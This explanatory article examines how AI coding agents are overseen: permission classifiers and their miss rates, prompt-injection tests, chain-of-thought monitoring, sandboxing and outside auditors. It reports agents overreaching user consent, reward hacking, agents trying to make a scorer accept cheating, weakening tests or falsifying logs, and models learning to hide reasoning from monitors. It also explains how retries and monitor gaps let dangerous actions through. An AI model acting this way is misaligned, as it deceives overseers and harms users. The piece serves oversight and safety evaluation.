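Tools that only read or search run without going through the classifier, and so do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and undo. Shell commands, web requests and actions outside the project go to the classifier unless one of the user's own narrow permission rules already allows them. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

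The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, it rereads the same input and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured both steps on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data thefts missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
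| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step can only release actions that the quick check blocked. It removed about 95% of the needless blocks, but it also released some dangerous actions, so the false-negative rate on real cases rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. (6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so that figure may be an average of several runs.) The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, which could be harder to catch.

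In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might overwrite the branch's history, which the user never mentioned. Removing the agent's prose can't fix this mistake, because the ambiguity is in the user's words.

#### What the error rates mean in use

The practical effect depends on how often an agent proposes something dangerous. Suppose it happens once in 1,000 actions. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are harmless:

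dangerous actions blocked: 100 × 0.83 = 83

dangerous actions missed: 100 × 0.17 = 17

harmless actions blocked: 99,900 × 0.004 ≈ 400

About five in six blocks are unnecessary, even though the false-positive rate is only 0.4%. Because the sample is small, the number of misses could be anywhere from 9 to 30.

A needless block does little harm, because the agent is told the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. This limit is important because retries also help an agent that keeps pursuing something dangerous. If each version of a command had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three would get through about 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³), though similar commands will usually get similar verdicts.

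When an agent delegates work to a subagent, its instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so whatever the subagent does looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task before the handover, while it is still recognisable as the agent's choice. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case the subagent was hijacked by something it read. If that review finds a problem, the software passes on the results with a warning.

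### Compared with people who approve commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the classifier replaces. Anthropic found in March that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. It interprets the high approval rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because if only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of them.

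Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

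Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. A similarly inattentive person reviewing the commands it let through would therefore catch very few of its misses.

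Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The study has serious limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, a week before making it the default on three of its plans. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose production database was at risk. A command inserted with no connection to the user's request should also be fairly easy to catch for a classifier that compares the two. The real overreaching actions in March grew out of the user's task, which may be why the classifier missed more of them.

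The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so an evaluator that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The false-positive rate from March suggests that the classifier wasn't blocking everything, but that rate was measured for an earlier version on different work.

Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they would differ if the safety systems flagged mild problems more often in one mode than in the other.

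Auto mode usually replaces something less than careful review. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. For those users, a classifier that misses 17% of overreaching actions is an improvement.

People may be better reviewers when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual commands, although plans may simply be wrong more often. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of Anthropic's customer stories, an engineer at the software company Gusto says he goes back to checking each call himself when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic also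 recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Few users will make that choice unprompted. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had no access to. The miss rate across all attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

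Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more context. Software now looks up whether an upload's destination is public or private, and checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it. The classifier still gets these facts from a source the agent doesn't write. This recovers some of the information lost by hiding tool results, and the agent has no chance to argue its case.

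Anthropic also commissioned a test of indirect prompt injection from Trajectory Labs. It used 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

| System | Permission mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, OpenAI's counterpart to auto mode | 5.83% |
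| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | No permission checks | 19.03% |

The zero is weak evidence that auto mode helps. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, it means two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the models resisted nearly every attack before any classifier was involved. The Codex results are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because the attack success rate was more than two thirds lower with Auto-review. The attacks on both systems were optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than designed to get past either reviewer. By the 3/n rule, zero successes in 72 scenarios is also still compatible with about 4% of similar scenarios being breakable.

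Independent researchers can run auto mode too, but they may not be testing the same evaluator. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of approval systems for coding agents, used auto mode as a baseline with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier model. This baseline tests Anthropic's rules and prompt, but not the model that normally applies them.

### What the evaluator's verdict may touch

Anthropic's results favour a classifier that can't read the agent's explanations, but OpenAI's earlier paper *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning helped a monitor. GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking by a more capable model during training when it could read the chain of thought than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

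The two findings are easier to reconcile if what matters is the text's purpose. An agent writes its messages for a reader and may have learned which explanations readers accept. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can contain things that training rewards it for keeping out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. That advantage lasts only while training doesn't reward the reasoning itself, since doing so can teach a model to hide its cheating.

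An evaluator that reads the chain of thought must not contribute to the reward. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines for the evidence a developer should assemble before continuing a major training run. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model.

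OpenAI still reads the reasoning for other purposes. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a monitoring system from October 2026 that works in several steps:

1. Small classifiers look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use.
3. If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, and can run code in isolation to check.

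OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the small classifiers don't flag. This gives an estimate of how much the classifiers miss, and any developer could do the same. The most sensitive work, including major training runs, goes straight to the reviewing model.

This system can read more than auto mode's classifier does because it doesn't have to approve each command before it runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. An agent can do a lot of damage in 30 minutes, so such a monitor can't replace an action classifier, which can also block a harmful action whose motive the agent has hidden. The monitor complements the classifier by detecting bad intentions behind actions that look harmless.

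A monitor can still influence training when it is kept out of the reward formula. If developers respond to alerts by changing training until the alerts stop, they are still selecting for models that the monitor doesn't flag. Redwood Research warns in its article on Anthropic's training errors that selecting against visible reward hacking may simply favour kinds that people can't see.

#### When graders read the reasoning by accident

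Both OpenAI and Anthropic have accidentally broken this boundary. According to Redwood Research, the affected grader in the case OpenAI disclosed scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's reviewer wrote that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the news had caused him.

The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only then. The share of all attempts involved would be

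0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently through a slip in its arithmetic.) OpenAI's tests could easily miss so small an effect on the grader, but a large enough training run might still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. Redwood considers it unlikely that the training suppressed anything so serious, and puts the chance at about 3%. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the scale of the training is a commercial secret.

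Anthropic has had at least three lapses. One was the error that exposed about 8% of the reasoning in the training of Claude Mythos. Redwood Research describes an earlier technical error that affected a much smaller share of the training of Opus 4.6, mostly near the end. The third lapse, with Opus 4, seems to have been caused by a misunderstanding about whether the company wanted to avoid such training at all.

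Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the graders received. If 8% of the samples contained reasoning, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.92^100 ≈ 99.98%

For the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01% of the samples, the same audit would have had about a 1% chance of finding it. An automated test that changes only the reasoning and checks whether the reward changes would suit such cases better. Researchers run the same experiment on judges when they hold x fixed and vary z, except that here the developer wants no effect. OpenAI has built a system that automatically detects this kind of training, and used it to find its own lapses.

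Hiding a model's reasoning from the grader would not guarantee that the reasoning is honest. Rewarding a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning. Developers also sometimes train new models on text from old ones, and the new models may learn to leave out the same things the old ones did. Redwood thinks both effects could matter more than the small amount of reasoning that OpenAI accidentally graded.

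### Where the evaluator runs

An agent should be able to write only x, the item being judged, in v = J(r, x, z). A bug-fixing agent that works on the same machine as its tests can often do more, such as weaken a test or edit the log of results. The evaluator can keep such changes from affecting the verdict by taking only the patch, applying it to a clean copy of the project on another machine, and running its own copy of the tests there.

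Auto mode doesn't provide this separation. It lets an agent edit any file inside the project without a check, and the tests are usually inside the project. This is reasonable if a person reviews the changes afterwards, but a developer who relies on passing tests as proof of a fix needs a copy of the tests that the agent can't access.

The test answers also need to be kept from the agents being judged. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) had agents write programs for a task on recordings of Quran recitation, then scored the programs on data the agents could see. Three runs with GPT-5.5 in Codex averaged 0.0071 and three with Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.0783, where lower is better. The researchers also counted identifiers written directly into the programs, which can be a sign of memorised answers, and found none in Claude's. The tenfold gap may therefore reflect how the agents treated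 the visible data more than which one wrote the better program. Finding out would require scoring the programs on data that neither agent had access to.

#### Isolation at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to make a scorer accept their cheating. OpenAI's response shows how much work isolation can take. Help Net Security reports that the company stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then assessed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also strengthened the isolation of untrusted code, cut back permanent permissions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. An agent may be able to use a shared service to get around other barriers and reach something it can't contact directly.

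OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). Each model works in a restricted environment inside a virtual machine, and the whole cluster is offline. OpenAI continually tests this system by having its strongest models try to get out or contact agents they should be isolated from.

Logs also have to be out of the agent's reach, since an evaluator or investigator may depend on them. OpenAI's September guidelines suggest write-once storage, which keeps a record that nobody can alter afterwards. This protects a transcript once the software has saved it, but doesn't help if the agent can falsify events before then, for example by making a failed test print that it passed.

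OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone isn't enough. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that the company restarted the training on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

#### Checks that run the work

Isolation keeps an agent away from the evaluator but doesn't make the evaluator accurate. No argument can change the result of a check that runs the agent's work, but such a check catches only the faults it tests for. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that stricter verdicts rejected 1,162 (16.7%) of 6,973 patches that had already passed their tests. The patches were for Django, a widely used web framework.

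A reviewer behind the tests can reduce this share. Suppose it blocks 10% of correct patches and accepts 30% of wrong ones. The share of accepted patches that are correct then rises from 83.3% to

0.833 × 0.90 / (0.833 × 0.90 + 0.167 × 0.30) ≈ 93.7%

The reviewer misses nearly a third of wrong patches but still cuts their share by more than half. This benefit will probably shrink if a developer trains an agent until its patches pass the review.

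For some work, an evaluator can demand a proof. The agent writes each step in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the ones before. The agent can't get an invalid step accepted by arguing for it. People still have to check that the proved statement is the one they wanted, so the weak point moves from J to r. Most of a coding agent's work has no formal specification, so it can't be checked this way.

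Another option is to make actions reversible. *Shall We Approve?* runs its agents in software that undoes a command if the approver blocks it. The approver can therefore see what a command does instead of predicting its effects from the text. This works for changes to files on an isolated machine, but nobody can undo a sent email or a leaked password, so a classifier still has to check for those before the command runs.

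### Who runs the evaluator

A developer that builds all these boundaries may still choose the tests, interpret the results and decide what to publish. OpenAI's September guidelines try to create some independence inside the company. According to 卜's Chinese-language report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report on the safety case for a training run, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training also stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

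The automatic stop is useful because, unlike the veto, it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to cause a delay. The people who hold the veto work for a company that earns nothing from a model it never finishes, although OpenAI also plans to assess the leaders in charge of a run partly on safety.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The blogger thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

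| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on internal-only models |
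| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access is nowhere near what Altman promised. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also consider the agreements a retreat from the pledge. They have a dispute with the company, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, describes something he saw in his last week there, when outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access.

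Apollo's terms show how a developer can limit an evaluator without dictating its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a finding, but it may not ask for a removal simply because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

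A visible gap is much better than a hidden one because readers can treat the conclusion with more caution. But they still can't tell whether the missing information was a minor detail or the most serious finding in the report.

Redwood's review of OpenAI's accidental grading suggests treating the missing evidence in any such report in three ways. Redwood found OpenAI's case very reasonable if readers assume the missing evidence supports the company, somewhat weaker if they ignore it, and not convincing at all if they assume OpenAI selected what to share in order to persuade. OpenAI had added answers to the most important questions after seeing a draft of the review, so outside pressure improved the evidence. But the review relied on goodwill, and OpenAI could have declined to answer.

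An evaluator can be captured without anyone asking it to lie. Dave and colleagues worried about evaluators earning income from the companies they evaluate, but even an unpaid evaluator needs a company's permission to evaluate it again. A company could also own an evaluator, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down.

METR and Redwood publicly reported finding vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems even though they depend on OpenAI for access, which is evidence that such dependence doesn't always prevent criticism. But published criticism can't show how often evaluators soften a conclusion or leave out a question, because readers can't see those changes.

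The companies may soon also have more influence over the rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Such a body could stop a developer from choosing the easiest test for its own model. If it also sets the terms for outside evaluators, the companies will be helping to write the criteria for their own evaluation.

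Audit laws such as Illinois SB 315 make outside scrutiny a legal duty. Developers can't refuse an audit under such a law, but the auditor isn't independent if the developer still chooses it, pays it and controls what it can inspect. A regulator could weaken the financial tie by choosing the auditor and paying it from a levy on all developers. The law would also have to specify the auditor's access to models, training records and staff.
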